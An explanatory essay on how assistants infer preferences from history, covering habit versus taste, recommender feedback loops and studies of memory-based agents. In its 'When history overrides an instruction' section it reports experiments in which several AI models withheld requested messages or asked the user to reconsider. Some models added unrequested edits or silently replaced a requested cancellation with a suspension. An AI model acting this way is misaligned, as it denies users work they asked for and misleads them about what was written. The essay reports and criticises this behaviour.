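The chance of choosing an option is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the options. The number γ measures state dependence. If γ is zero, the last choice doesn't affect the next one.

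Suppose Thai and pizza are the only options and cost the same. One person likes Thai one point more than pizza and has no habit. Another likes both equally but has a γ of 1.

| | Taste only | Habit only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of Thai after a Thai dinner | 73% | 73% |
| Chance of Thai after a pizza | 73% | 27% |

An assistant can therefore tell the two people apart by what they eat after a pizza, but not by a run of Thai dinners. At most two of the ten recorded Fridays come right after a dinner that wasn't Thai. If the person went straight back to Thai both times, and the Indian meal counts like the pizza, those two Fridays favour taste over habit by about 7 to 1. Even a memory note with the count of eight in ten would lose this evidence, because it leaves out the order of the dinners.

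Differences between people can look like habit. Suppose half of a company's customers have a lasting preference for Thai food, the other half have an equally strong preference for pizza, and nobody has any habits. In their combined records, people order Thai 61% of the time after a Thai dinner and 39% of the time after a pizza, because most people who order Thai are the ones who prefer it. A passing craving can also look like habit, since someone in the mood for noodles all month will order them repeatedly and then stop.

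A temporary discount can help distinguish these explanations. If a half-price offer leads both people in the table to order pizza one Friday, the one with a lasting taste for Thai will probably return to it the next week, while the one with a habit will probably order pizza again at full price.

In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) studied purchases of packaged consumer goods. Shoppers were more likely to buy a brand they had bought before, even with flexible controls for differences in taste between shoppers. Temporary changes in taste didn't explain the pattern either, so buying a brand seems to have made shoppers more likely to buy it again.

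Dubé and colleagues then compared three possible reasons for that effect. Buying or using a brand might make people like it more (loyalty), shoppers might avoid the effort of looking for alternatives (search), or they might know more about a brand they have already tried (learning). Their data fitted loyalty, but not search or learning.

Of loyalty, search and learning, loyalty gives an assistant the best reason to rely on past choices. If eating Thai has made someone fonder of it, they do want Thai now, even if a different first order would have led them to prefer something else. But search and learning could matter more for dinner than for groceries. A shopper sees rival brands on the same shelf every week and can try one cheaply, while people usually know much less about a restaurant they have never visited.

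The size of the effect is also hard to measure, because purchase records usually start after people have formed their habits. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, used simulations and real shopping records to show that common ways of handling this missing past distort the estimate, which could be off by a factor of 2 to 2.5 even with fairly long records. Their correction assumes that prices and choices had already settled into a stable pattern, which is plausible for established groceries but less plausible for the orders of someone who has just moved to a new city and installed a delivery app.

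### The London Underground strike

Commuters, like diners, may know little about the options they haven't tried. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (2015; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2017), Larcom, Rauch and Willems used a London Underground strike to find out whether people's regular routes were their best ones. The strike disrupted service on February 5 and 6, 2014, and closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of that time.

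London's transport authority gave the researchers its records of journeys from January 19 to February 15. Each Oyster card, the rechargeable card most passengers used, had its own number, so the researchers could follow individual commuters. They selected 18,113 who had travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal weekday and on at least one strike day. They compared how disrupted and undisrupted commuters changed their behaviour after the strike.

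The clearest results come from 6,946 people who had used the same entry and exit stations on all ten working days before the strike. By February 14, those who had changed their journey during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely to be making a different journey than those who hadn't. *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015), the researchers' own summary, describes this as around one in 20 commuters sticking with their new routes.

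People who changed their journey during the strike may have been readier to change anyway. Comparing people whose usual station closed with everyone else largely avoids this problem and gives a smaller difference of 2.6 points. Larcom and colleagues think the true figure is closer to 5.4, because some people in the comparison group also had to change their route when a station in the middle of their journey closed.

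Larcom and colleagues conclude that the strike taught some commuters about better routes and so made the network more efficient. They also found a stronger effect where the Underground map is more distorted, which suggests that poor information had kept people on worse routes. The map shows how lines connect rather than how far apart stations are. Covent Garden and Leicester Square, for example, are 260 metres apart, but many people take the train between them.

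The argument depends on the assumption that commuters preferred the new route if they could have gone back to their old one but didn't. An assistant makes the same assumption about Thai dinners. But the strike may only have replaced one habit with another, and the assumption about dinners is open to the same doubt. The researchers reply that habits usually take much longer than two days to form, and that many commuters kept trying alternatives before settling on one. One commuter who had always started from Sydenham tried Elverson Road during the strike, switched between the two afterwards, and then chose Elverson Road. This is good evidence that the commuter had compared them, although the data end too soon after the strike to show whether such changes lasted for months.

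The study doesn't show that the other 19 in 20 had already found their best route, because they had only two days to look for a better one, in unusually crowded conditions. It also doesn't show that one in 20 of people's other habits is a mistake. A commuter mostly wants to reach the same place quickly and comfortably, whereas someone choosing dinner may enjoy variety. But the commuters had made the same choice ten times in a row, and some still preferred another route once they had tried it.

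### How often preferences change

Even a record of what someone really liked can go out of date. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) asked 160 people to rate everyday preferences, such as food and daily routines, seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants also described a new experience they expected to have in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again in the next survey.

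The researchers analysed 470 of these events that had taken place or were under way. After 17.5% of them, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale, for example from 6 to 3. When moves of two points were also counted, the figure was 45.7%.

The events may not have caused all of this change. People's ratings vary a little even when nothing has happened, and these figures include no comparison group without an event. Participants had also picked preferences they thought the event might change. Nearly all of them were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Still, large changes within two weeks seem common enough that an assistant shouldn't treat last year's preferences as settled.

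### Changes that people announce

A change in preference should be easiest for an assistant to handle when the person states it. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the latest value when earlier ones remain in the conversation. For example, if someone's meal preference has changed from gluten-free to Mediterranean, the model should answer "Mediterranean".

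Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was nearly perfect on long prompts in which no values had changed, but it made more mistakes as the number of old values grew. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right item. Larger models did better, and GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly even when each prompt contained 256 old values.

Newer models still often failed when they had to work out the current state from a long chain of changes. The researchers gave them warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations, in which later steps depended on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's failures came from reaching its output limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a summary of the current state instead. A dinner history is much simpler than a warehouse log, so these scores don't predict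 how often an assistant would choose the wrong dinner on Friday.

Guo and colleagues also found that two smaller models still had the current value internally when they answered with an old one. They trained a simple classifier to identify the current value from the model's internal state. When the model had answered with an old value, the classifier gave the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama.

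The researchers trace this to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs different parts of the text it has read. A simplified version of their explanation is:

share of attention on the current value = e^c / (e^c + k × e^o)

Here *c* is the attention score of the current value, *o* is the score of each old value, and *k* is the number of old values. Suppose someone has changed their preference four times, and the current value scores one point higher than each old one. The current value gets 40% of the attention, and each old value gets 15%. Together the old values get 60%, so the model is more likely to copy one of them than the current value.

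Mentioning an old preference again can make a model more likely to give an outdated answer, even when the wording makes clear that the preference no longer applies. Moving such a mention closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, although GPT-4o gave none in either case. Removing outdated preferences from the text before the model reads it would help, at least for weaker models. Belief-based memory can do this by marking them as superseded.

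### Changes that people only imply

People often mention an event without saying what it changes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they enjoy cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions breaking a leg. If the user then asks for a commute plan, the assistant shouldn't suggest cycling, even though the user never said they had stopped.

The researchers wrote 400 scenarios of this kind, each with three questions. In the cycling case, one question is whether the user still cycles to work. Another is a request for a bike maintenance plan, based on the false assumption that they do. The third is simply a request for a commute plan. The best model they tested answered 55.2% of all the questions correctly.

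Some of the intended answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved away, but they could be on holiday. The broken leg is a clearer case, but it doesn't show that the user has stopped liking cycling. The assistant should set that memory aside until the leg heals, instead of deleting it.

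Li and colleagues tested models on implied changes in preferences on a larger scale. They generated six months of conversations for each of 360 fictional users, whose preferences sometimes changed after a life event. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. The models had to choose the most suitable of five replies. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies usually suited the old preference.

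The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. The test included only questions that five models had got wrong without the history, which partly explains the low scores. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 percentage points. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Relying on old preferences was therefore a consistent problem in this test, but it explained little of the overall difficulty.

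A follow-up test gives stronger evidence that models fail to infer that a user's preferences have changed. For 200 questions about changed preferences, the researchers gave two newer models only the relevant conversations, then added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
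| Relevant conversations plus a stated change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on those conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, but the added sentence did. A paraphrase that avoided naming the new preference worked almost as well, so the models weren't just matching words. Having the models keep notes made the results worse, even though the researchers had told them to record any preference that changed.

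Searching the history for similar text didn't solve the problem either. One standard method found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking passages at random would have found it for 22.1%. A search for "dinner" is unlikely to find a message about a new baby, even if the baby is why the person now wants to eat at six.

An assistant that assumed a new preference after every event would usually be wrong, because most events in the study of real people did not produce a large shift. When human annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, the majority picked the intended new preference in 87% of the 60 cases tested, but they already knew that something might have changed. An assistant would do better to ask, "Do you still want dinner at eight now that the baby's here?"

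### When history overrides an instruction

In these cases, the assistant has to guess because the person hasn't said what they want. Following the person's history instead of a clear instruction is a more serious failure. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies this failure in conversations where the user changes their mind.

In the main test, the user was a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. Six models each discussed the decision with the executive over ten rounds. The executive then asked for a message that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to reinstate Alex after insisting that the removal was right. Each model did this 45 times:

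| Model | Wrote the requested message |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 |

Claude mostly withheld the message and asked the executive to explain or reconsider. Without any earlier conversation, the five models Yang tested wrote the message every time, so they didn't object to the request itself. But Kimi and GLM resisted reinstating Alex much more than ruling out a return, which suggests that their view of the decision also influenced their responses.

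The assistants made changes that nobody had requested in 71 of the 197 messages they wrote, mostly by adding an apology or softening the tone. In a second test, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. The assistants wrote an email stating that decision in only 9 of 90 responses. They withheld the email in 45 responses and, in the other 36, changed the decision to a pause or delay in going public.

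Yang then tested what people do when they receive such a substitute. In an invented investment scenario, 360 people worked with an assistant on a letter supporting a startup. They later chose to withdraw their money and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. Each participant saw one of six scripted versions of the assistant's replies, assigned at random.

In one version, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, without pointing out the difference. Of the 60 people in this group, 45 (75%) sent the suspension letter, 7 sent a corrected cancellation letter and 8 sent nothing. When the assistant followed the instruction, 53 of 60 people sent the cancellation letter. People who received the substitute were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind.

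Some of those 45 people may have been happy to suspend the investment. When Yang asked them what they wanted, 34 said to suspend it and 11 said they still wanted to cancel. Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so it's unclear from their answers whether they had noticed the change and agreed with it. Even among people whose assistant had written the correct letter, 43% later said they preferred suspension, which suggests that many participants didn't feel strongly about a decision in an invented scenario. Participants also couldn't edit the letter directly, though they could ask for changes.

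By contrast, when the assistant openly questioned or opposed the cancellation before writing the letter, only 47% to 60% of people sent one, but every letter they sent carried out the cancellation. Asking permission to give an opinion had much the same effect, with 61% sending a letter. Asking "Are you sure?" can therefore stop people from acting, but at least they know the assistant has raised a doubt.

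These experiments used history from a single conversation or scenario, so they don't show how often assistants with long-term memory behave this way. But if someone says "cancel my Friday Thai order," an assistant would be wrong to pause it for a month because they have always come back to Thai. However strong the habit is, they have already said what they want, so the assistant doesn't need to infer it from their history.

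### Which history to trust, and for how long

A standing instruction is usually the best evidence in a person's history of what they want now. In one public account that Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The programmer had asked for the rule to apply to later requests, but should still be able to cancel it. An assistant should also keep applying a stated allergy until the person corrects it, because wrongly dropping it could do far more harm than keeping it too long.

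Among ordinary choices, the best evidence of what a person wants is a return to something after trying alternatives. Someone who has eaten at six restaurants and gone back to the Thai one has given better evidence of preferring it than someone who has ordered Thai 50 times and nothing else. Repetition alone predicts the next order well, but it is weaker evidence of whether the person would like another restaurant more. A choice made under a constraint, such as ordering Thai because nothing else was open, is good evidence only while the constraint lasts.

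How long to trust a preference depends on how often preferences of that kind change. In the earlier dinner example, a wrong meal cost the person 6 and answering a question cost 0.5. Asking "Do you still want Thai?" is therefore worthwhile once the chance that the preference has changed exceeds 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 8%. If the chance of a change is the same every month, the results are:

| Chance of change each month | Still holds after a year | Ask again after |
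|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 9 months |
| 5% | 54% | 2 months |
| 20% | 7% | 1 month |

These rates are invented, and a company would have to estimate the real ones separately for tastes, routines and temporary plans. A life event is a reason to ask sooner. If the person orders Thai again, the assistant can measure the preference's age from that order, but only if the person made the choice themselves. An order that the assistant placed from the old record adds little new evidence about what they want.

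## Whether recommendation loops narrow what people choose

An assistant that counts its own orders as evidence can grow more confident without learning anything. With ten real orders and five imaginary ones, the Bayesian calculation put the chance of Thai at 9 in 15, or 60%. Suppose the assistant now orders Thai on 40 Fridays without asking, the person eats it every time, and the assistant records each dinner as if the person had chosen it:

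chance of Thai = (9 + 40) / (15 + 40) = 49/55 = 89%

The person has chosen nothing in those 40 weeks, and the assistant now has much less reason to ask. The value of a question is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the 6 points lost on a wrong dinner. At the start, that was 2.4 points. The assistant now estimates the chance of a mistake at 6/55, so a question is worth 6/55 × 6, or about 0.65 points. If the person loses 1 point by having to answer, then by this formula asking is no longer worthwhile after 21 automatic orders.

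An assistant that followed the formula from the beginning would have asked in the first week, so something else has to start the loop. It could start when a person says "just order the usual" during a busy month, or because current assistants tend to guess silently.

How far the estimate drifts depends on how often the person objects. Suppose they would really prefer something else on two Fridays in five, so that 16 of the 40 dinners are wrong, and that whenever they object they say what they wanted instead:

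| Wrong dinners the person corrects | Thai in the new record | Estimate for Thai | Apparent value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 40 of 40 | 89% | 0.65 |
| 4 of 16 | 36 of 40 | 82% | 1.09 |
| 8 of 16 | 32 of 40 | 75% | 1.53 |
| 16 of 16 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 2.40 |

The estimate stays where it began if the person corrects every mistake, or if the assistant leaves its own orders out of the count. But Sunstein's work on defaults suggests that people tend to let small mistakes go, so real cases probably fall nearer the top of the table.

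The person's tastes don't change in this calculation. Their diet narrows from Thai on three Fridays in five to Thai every Friday, but they still want something else as often as before. A study that counts only what people consume can't distinguish this from a real change in taste.

### Loops in simulation

Companies rarely let outside researchers experiment on their users for long, so much of the work on these loops uses simulated people. The results depend heavily on what the researchers assume those people would choose without recommendations.

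Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 people with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared, and each person then picked one item based on a nearly accurate idea of what they would enjoy and the order in which the system listed the options. The researchers compared ordinary recommenders with one that listed items at random and an ideal one that was given everyone's true tastes.

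They measured how alike two people's choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. If one person has eaten Thai, pizza and Indian, and another has eaten Thai, pizza and Ethiopian, they share two cuisines out of four and score 0.5. When a recommender learned from people's choices only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the effect then faded. When it retrained at every step on choices it had already influenced, the extra similarity kept growing without making people enjoy their choices more. Users whose enjoyment fell furthest below the ideal generally overlapped most with their nearest neighbour.

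This is good evidence that a loop can do harm without changing anyone's tastes. It is less relevant to a habit of choosing Thai food, because the study compares people with one another and its simulation didn't let anyone choose the same item twice.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes move. In their basic model, a person's interest in an item rises a little when they click on it and falls a little when they see it and don't click. The chance of a click depends on current interest:

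chance of a click = 1 / (1 + e^(−interest))

An interest of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of a click, so interest rises more often than it falls. At −0.5 the chance is 38%, and interest usually falls further. Small likes and dislikes therefore both tend to grow stronger. The researchers prove that, under fairly mild conditions, if the system keeps showing an item, interest in it eventually drifts without limit, which they call degeneracy.

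In their simulation, each system showed five items at a time from a catalogue of 100. Every system except the random one soon concentrated on about five items, and so did the person's strongest interests. Thompson sampling, which picks each option in proportion to its chance of being best, slowed this drift compared with a system that knew the person's current interests exactly and always showed the top five. But adding a little randomness to the system with exact knowledge sped up the drift, because it found items whose appeal grew faster. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed it. Steadily adding new items worked better, and stopped the drift under Thompson sampling, though not under the system with exact knowledge.

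The runaway interest comes from the assumption that enjoying something makes people want more of it. Jiang and colleagues also analyse a simpler equation, which in its plainest form is:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest

If *k* is 0.1, an interest that starts at 1 reaches 6.7 after 20 servings. If *k* is −0.1, because the person tires of the item a little each time, the interest falls to 0.12. The simulation can't show which is closer to the truth for Thai food on Fridays, because that depends on how people respond to repetition.

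*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation that started from a million ratings by 6,040 members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In each of 20 rounds, simulated members picked films from their recommendations, mostly near the top of the list, and the system learned from their choices. With all three recommenders tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds, and the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's recommendations shrank.

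The mix of genres in people's profiles also moved away from where it began. It moved further for women, who supplied only a quarter of the ratings, and their profiles came to resemble those of the membership as a whole. Mansoury and colleagues say that the change is in how the system represents people's preferences, and that the preferences themselves may not have changed. The dinner assistant confuses the two when it reaches 89%. The simulation also leaves out everything people watch without a recommendation, so new evidence reaches the profiles only through the loop.

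### When each person's choices spread out and everyone's converge

Recommendations can narrow what one person chooses or the range of choices across a whole population, and one can happen without the other. Suppose four people each eat a different kind of food: Thai, pizza, Indian and Ethiopian. If a recommender leads all four to alternate between Thai and pizza, each person goes from one kind of food to two, while the total across the group falls from four to two.

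In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated shopping. They started with the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people and simulated two more years, retraining the recommender as new purchases came in. They varied how often people took a recommendation, from never to always.

Their measure of individual diversity is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Here it measures how unevenly a person's purchases fall across the items they have bought:

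G = (sum of |wᵢ − wⱼ| over all ordered pairs of items) / (2 × d² × w̄)

In this formula, *wᵢ* is how many times the person bought item *i*, *d* is the number of different items they bought, and *w̄* is the average number of purchases per item. A lower score means the purchases are spread more evenly across those items, which the researchers count as more diversity. Eight Thai dinners, one pizza and one Indian meal give 0.47, while four Thai, three pizzas and three Indian meals give 0.07. For collective diversity, the researchers apply the same formula to everyone's combined purchases.

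As people took more recommendations, their own purchases became more even with every recommender tested. Total purchases became less even with most of them. The two most different systems were NeuMF, the most accurate, and LightGCN, which at full adoption recommended only the 20 most popular items. These are the changes when people always followed the recommendations, compared with never following them:

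| | NeuMF | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of one person's purchases | −35% | −11% |
| Unevenness of everyone's purchases together | About the same | +28% |
| Overlap between different people's purchases | −33% | +110% |

The individual result relies on the Gini coefficient, which ignores how many different things a person buys. Someone who eats Thai for all ten dinners scores zero, the most diverse score possible. Someone who splits ten dinners evenly between Thai and pizza also scores zero, and so counts as more diverse than the person with three cuisines. The finding therefore shows that people spread their purchases more evenly over the things they bought, but doesn't establish that they tried more things. Barlacchi and colleagues say that the apparent rise in individual diversity mostly reflects repeat purchases of items that were already popular.

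The result also depends on what the recommenders were compared with. When simulated shoppers chose for themselves, 40% of the options they considered were popular with everyone, 40% were things they often bought already, and only 20% were new to them. Shoppers with such strong habits have plenty of room to spread their purchases more evenly. Heavy and medium buyers accounted for most of the improvement, and the lightest buyers hardly changed. If the simulated shoppers had been more inclined to explore, the same recommenders might have narrowed their choices.

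### People who narrow without help

The same problem arises in real data, because some people's choices narrow whether or not they follow recommendations. Nguyen and colleagues (2014) tracked MovieLens members over time and divided each person's later ratings into blocks of ten. They compared "followers", who took a recommendation from the site in at least half of their blocks, with members who never took one. They used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were.

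The recommendations became narrower over time, and so did the range of films that people rated. But that range narrowed less for people who followed the recommendations than for people who ignored them. In their paper, Nguyen, Hui and three colleagues describe the narrowing of the recommendations as slight, and report that people who followed them also gave films higher ratings.

The researchers didn't assign anyone to follow recommendations, so curious people may have been both readier to accept a suggestion and more likely to keep exploring by themselves. People may also rate only some of the films they see, which makes ratings an imperfect measure of viewing. The study is better evidence against the simpler claim that the recommender must be what causes narrowing over time, because the range of films also narrowed for people who never followed its recommendations.

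Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, reproduced this pattern in a simulation. Each user consumed increasingly similar items even without recommendations. Recommendations reduced that narrowing but made users' choices more alike, much like the four people in the example who all end up eating Thai and pizza.

Someone who keeps ordering Thai dinners through an assistant might have settled into Thai anyway. To blame the assistant, we would have to know what they would have eaten without it, or with an assistant that behaved differently.

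### Self-chosen and automatic listening

Evidence from Spotify is less favourable to recommendations. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, analysed about 70 billion plays by over 100 million people in July 2019. They separated music that people picked themselves, for instance by searching or playing their own collections, from music picked for them through playlists and radio stations on the service.

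The researchers placed each song in a mathematical space, close to songs that often appear on the same playlists, and measured how tightly a person's listening clustered around its centre. Unlike a count of items, this measure accounts for how different the songs are. Someone who plays two Beatles songs equally often and someone who divides their time evenly between a funk song and a Gregorian chant have the same spread of plays, but the second person's tastes are much broader.

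Anderson and colleagues found that the great majority of listeners picked more varied music themselves than the service picked for them. People whose listening became more varied over the following year also tended to move away from automatic playlists and radio. Recommendations may narrow people's listening, or people may turn on a radio station when they want more of the same and search when they want a change. The researchers acknowledge both explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them.

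They also found that people kept much the same place on the scale from narrow to broad. The correlation between people's scores was 0.72 from one month to the next and still 0.56 after a year. That suggests a lasting trait, but it doesn't rule out a loop, because the correlation would have been just as high if everyone's listening had narrowed by the same amount.

In one part of the study, the researchers randomly assigned 540,000 Spotify listeners to different ways of ordering the songs in playlists such as "All Out 80s" for a week. Choosing songs close to a person's existing taste, instead of the most popular ones, increased plays by 26% among people with narrow tastes and 10% among those with broad tastes. The test didn't measure whether anyone's listening narrowed, but it shows why a system that learns from plays might personalize most for the people who already have the least variety,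 since personalizing increases their plays the most.

Another music study, summarized by the French research unit Géographie-cités, found that recommendations from algorithms and from human editors may have opposite effects on variety, depending on the kind of user. It also found that popular French radio stations generally repeated songs more than people did in their own streaming, though the stations often played more songs by less popular artists. A person who gives up recommendations for radio may therefore hear more repetition.

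### Personal history against popularity, at random

The experiment closest to the choice between Thai and pizza took place on Spotify in spring 2019. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. All of them saw a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. Spotify had divided its users into groups, and half the groups saw ten podcasts predicted from their music listening and demographic details. The other half saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. In effect, the experiment compared a default based on personal history with one based on typical preferences.

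| Over two weeks | Personalized list compared with popular list |
|---|---|
| Podcasts played per person | +28.9% |
| People who played any podcast | +36.3% |
| Variety per person, among those who played a podcast | −11.5% |
| Variety per person, counting everyone | +21.2% |
| Differences between listeners | +6.0% |

The first two rows support using personal history. The personalized list led more people to try a podcast, although those who would have tried one anyway played slightly fewer.

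The two rows about individual variety show opposite results because they cover different people. The researchers measured variety with entropy across 13 podcast categories, and anyone who played nothing scored zero. The personalized list brought in many new listeners, so it raised average variety across everyone. Among people who played at least one podcast, average variety was lower with the personalized list. That second comparison doesn't by itself show that the list reduced variety, because the list also changed who became a listener.

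To deal with this, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast whichever list they saw. Their entropy fell by 0.070. The dinner record's entropy of 0.64 would fall by the same amount if Thai's share rose from 80% to about 83%. The estimate assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between people.

The labels could also explain some of the drop. Someone who plays only one podcast has an entropy of zero if it has a single category label, but 0.69 if it is labelled both "Comedy" and "Stories". If the personalized podcasts had fewer labels, variety would appear to fall even if people listened to just as many shows. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the difference comes from this, though they argue that a show with fewer labels probably covers fewer topics.

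The result in the last row of the table is more secure. People who saw personalized lists became less like one another, which supports the suspicion that giving everybody the popular choice makes a population more uniform. Using personal history as the default narrowed each listener's range, while using popularity made listeners more alike.

Other field experiments reached different results. Holtz and colleagues report that Claussen, Peukert and Sen found in 2019 that personalization on a news site reduced the variety of what each reader chose, even in sections that weren't personalized. In the same year, Lee and Hosanagar found that introducing a recommender in online retail left the variety of each shopper's purchases unchanged or slightly higher, but made purchases more concentrated overall.

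Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in measures, algorithms and settings explain the conflict with the retail study. The measure can't be the whole explanation, because personalization still spread listening over more podcasts when they used a measure of concentration like the ones common in retail research. The baseline used for comparison may matter more. Almost any personalized system will spread attention more widely than a list of the ten most popular shows, but perhaps not more widely than people browsing by themselves.

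### Whether a narrower diet becomes a narrower taste

The Spotify experiment also measured listening from other parts of the app, where the lists didn't differ. Among people who played podcasts there, variety was 3.3% lower in the personalized group. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations could affect preferences. But the same result could occur without any change in taste, if people found a show on the home page and then played the next episode from their library.

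The differences between the two groups shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. This is evidence against a lasting change after two weeks of exposure, but it is weaker than it seems. Spotify briefly removed the row and then, in late May, gave everyone the personalized version in a less prominent place. Both groups then saw the same kind of list, which would have made any remaining difference harder to find.

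If what people are shown changes their tastes, the loop runs through the person as well as through the system's records. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, a position paper by Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), describes an account of this process called reinforcing spirals, which the media researcher M. D. Slater set out in 2007. People choose what to watch or read partly because of their interests. What they encounter may then change those interests, which affects what they choose next.

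On this account, requests and repeated choices may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure, or both. For example, someone might ask an assistant for Thai food partly because the assistant has been ordering it.

Li and colleagues stress that spirals don't always escalate, despite their name. Other experiences can strengthen or weaken them. A friend might suggest Ethiopian food, the person might get bored, or the Thai restaurant might change its cook.

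The habit model from grocery research shows how a loop through the person can fade. Suppose someone likes Thai and pizza equally but leans towards whatever they had last time, with a γ of 1. The assistant orders Thai every Friday for 40 weeks and then stops. Their chance of choosing Thai is 73% on the first Friday after that, 61% on the second, 55% on the third and 52% on the fourth. The effect nearly disappears within a month because only the last dinner matters in this model. If each Thai dinner also made them like Thai a little more in a lasting way, as in Jiang and colleagues' model, a year of them could leave the person with a much stronger taste for it.

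The grocery studies suggest that one choice affects the next. How much of the effect builds up and how long it lasts remain uncertain. To find out, researchers would have to follow people after the recommendations stop, while the alternatives stay equally easy to choose.

### From listing options to placing the order

A recommender usually leaves the final choice to the person, and it can treat scrolling past a podcast as evidence against that podcast. An assistant that orders dinner and treats silence as approval has worse evidence of what the person wants than a recommender that shows ten options and records which one the person picked.

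Barlacchi and colleagues' version in which people always accept recommendations is the closest simulation to an assistant that acts for its user. But that system picked each purchase from a list of 20 items, favouring those with higher scores, so an assistant that always orders its best guess would concentrate choices more. With starting estimates of 60% Thai, 23% pizza and 17% Indian, an assistant that picked in proportion would order something other than Thai on two Fridays in five on average, while one that always took its top guess would order Thai every week.

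People also keep some of their variety by choosing outside the system. In the Spotify experiment, listeners' variety was 17.7% lower on the home page, where the personalized list appeared, but only 3.3% lower elsewhere. Someone who lets an assistant choose dinner on Fridays but picks their own on other nights has similar protection, and the assistant could also learn from what they pick. Both advantages are lost if the assistant chooses every meal.

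In some ways an assistant is easier to correct than a feed. Li and colleagues point out that a feed learns from clicks and viewing time, while an assistant also receives requests, corrections and explanations. A person can say "I'm getting tired of Thai", which is far more informative than one cancelled order. They also suggest that conversation and memory could strengthen the loop, because the assistant can adapt its next suggestion to the person's latest answer and carry a mistaken assumption into later conversations. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about how assistants might work, and did not measure whether the effect is stronger than in a feed.

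The evidence from recommenders is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of some effects than their size. It gives good reason to expect personal defaults to keep people different from one another, and some reason to expect each person's choices to narrow. It doesn't cover what happens after months of automatic orders. The Spotify experiment covered a period with only two Fridays, while the assistant in the example took 40 Friday dinners to reach 89%.

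## What happens when assistants with memory choose or answer

A recommender that lists ten podcasts leaves the person to pick one, but a language model can also make the choice. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested how letting a model choose changes what people end up with. The figures below come from the revised version of the paper, which first appeared in September 2025. The generic agent in their studies was given no information about the person, like an assistant that orders pizza because most people do. The personalized agent was given a description of the person, some of their past choices, or both.

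The researchers asked how unusual the agents' choices were compared with everyone else's, and how much the choices varied for one person. Ordering pizza for the person who usually eats Thai food would make their choices less unusual, while ordering Thai every week would make them less varied.

### Choosing between pages people already followed

The first study used Facebook data on 1,000 Americans from 2007 to 2012. For each person, the researchers drew 100 pages the person followed and split them into 50 pairs. GPT-4o picked one page from each pair. The personalized version of the agent also saw the person's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line profile based on their status updates. For comparison, the researchers picked a page from each pair at random. Because the person followed both pages, the agent could only choose which existing interests to keep.

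A set of pages counted as more unusual if its typical page had fewer followers. In this dataset, Eminem had 12,353 followers and Edith Piaf had 69. Breadth of topics was entropy divided by its maximum, so the ten recorded dinners would score 0.64 ÷ 1.10, or 0.58. A second measure of breadth was how much the pages' followers differed in personality.

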